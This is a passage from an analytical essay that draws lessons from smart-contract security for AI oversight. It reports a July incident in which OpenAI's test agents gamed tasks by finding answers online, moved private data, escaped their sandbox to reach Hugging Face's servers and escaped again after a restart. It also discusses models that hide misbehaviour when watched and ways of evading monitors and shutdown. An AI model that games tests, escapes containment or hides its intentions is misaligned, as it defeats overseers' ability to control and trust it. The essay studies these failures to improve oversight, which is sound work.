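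A long period without attacks is also harder to interpret for powerful AI than for smart contracts. A thief who finds a flaw in a contract usually has a reason to use it before somebody else does. But according to the Astral Codex Ten post, a hostile superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning. If so, its overseers could learn almost nothing from the absence of small attacks.

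Removing the systems that fail testing can then create false confidence. Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 80 are safe, 10 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when nobody is watching. Testing removes the 10 that misbehave openly. This reduces the share of dangerous models from 20% to about 11%, but testing does not catch the dangerous ones that remain. If the company responds to the clean results by testing less or giving its models more freedom, it may end up worse off than before.

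The agents in July did not plot patiently or in secret. OpenAI says they were trying to complete their tests, partly by finding the answers online. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. Some refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold.

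The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", is fairly good evidence that today's models can misbehave visibly, and for causes developers can address, before they are capable of something worse. It is not evidence that there will be similar warnings with later models.

### Small stakes and stop switches

A new protocol can cap its deposits so that an early flaw costs little. AI companies similarly limit who can use a model or what it can access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. After the July incident, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

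A deposit cap works because it limits what a thief can take to a known sum. Nobody can calculate a similar maximum for the harm an AI agent could do if it can reach the internet. OpenAI's hacking tests were supposed to put nothing outside the sandbox at risk, which is partly why the models ran with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Limits on AI therefore have to begin during training, and they need the same scrutiny as a contract that holds money. Developers also need a rule for when to relax those limits. OpenAI says it wants more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model pursues the goals its developers intend, before the large run goes ahead, but it does not specify in its post how much evidence would be enough.

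If a limit fails, somebody has to stop the system. OpenAI now requires staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when staff who received an alert needed a reason to stop the test. Pausing within half an hour would have been quick enough, because the agents reached Hugging Face's servers two weeks after that alert.

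But a temporary stop is not enough. OpenAI interrupted the agents in early July and restarted the tests, and the agents escaped again within days. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who may approve a restart.

People may be too slow to stop faster incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a filter that looks for attempts to escape a test. The filter blocks any it detects before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It resembles a smart contract's run-time check and has the same weakness, which is that its designers have to anticipate what a bad action looks like. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

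These measures lack a public record of tests. Elem and Talmon could compare emergency powers only because smart-contract incidents are public. AI companies could run regular drills in which outsiders set off a realistic alarm without warning, then publish how long the company took to stop. A drill should include a model that has obtained the monitoring system's credentials. None of this helps once a model's weights have been released, because the company can no longer shut it down.

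### Reviewers inside the company

Outside reviewers used to see most AI models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a review could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began during training. The model mainly responsible was never meant for public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also argues that the risk depends as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Smart-contract audits have the same gap, because they usually don't cover how staff guard their keys.

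In early 2026, METR tried a broader kind of review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. On 15 October, Anthropic went further and announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

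These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. On 20 October, METR published a review it had agreed to under the earlier arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report and that Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions.

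The access has improved more than the public's ability to check the results. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR did list the important evidence it could not discuss. Clients of smart-contract auditors can keep a whole audit report private.

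Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners answer to a government regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only persuade and publish. The companies also choose their reviewers and can decline to renew the arrangement, which gives reviewers some reason to avoid offending them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An industry-wide fund, with someone other than the companies choosing the reviewers, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

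Even then, it may be hard to tell whether the reviews prevent harm. Researchers with thousands of protocols to compare could not settle this for audits, and there are only a few leading AI companies. The companies should at least keep records that would make a later comparison possible, such as what each reviewer warned about and what the company did next.

### Reports, post-mortems and keys

AI companies already pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. Nobody had jailbroken the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the public could not use the main model, so such a bounty would not have helped. The people who could have reported the problem early were OpenAI's staff and the owners of the systems the agents entered. A company could reward employees whose warnings lead it to stop a test. It could also make its agents identify themselves on other people's websites and give an address for complaints.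 The Philadelphia police might then have found out about the false tip in July. An agent trying to get around its restrictions might not identify itself, so this would work best for honest mistakes.

Public post-mortems have depended largely on companies' willingness to write them. About two days before OpenAI published its unusually frank one, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Legal pressure can force out facts companies would prefer to hide, but it can also lead other companies to write less down. Aviation regulators address this by not punishing some safety problems that are reported voluntarily. A similar rule for AI could set a deadline much shorter than 81 days for telling victims, and give some protection to companies that meet it.

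The crypto lesson that needs the least adaptation is to protect keys and the people who hold them. An AI model's weights are like a private key in that whoever copies them has them for good. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has something close to an open-weight model and can remove its safeguards. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to others.

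Attackers are at least as likely to get in through staff. Binance said that the intruders behind the $6.3 billion theft of October 2026 had used a fake recruitment process, and Immunefi described six months of social engineering before the theft from Drift. AI companies employ many people whom attackers would want to deceive, and embedded evaluators with an employee's access add to the number. An AI company can require several approvals before anyone copies a model's weights, much as crypto projects split their keys among several signers. Splitting keys does little good if one attack can compromise enough of the signers, as happened at Radiant and Chainflip.
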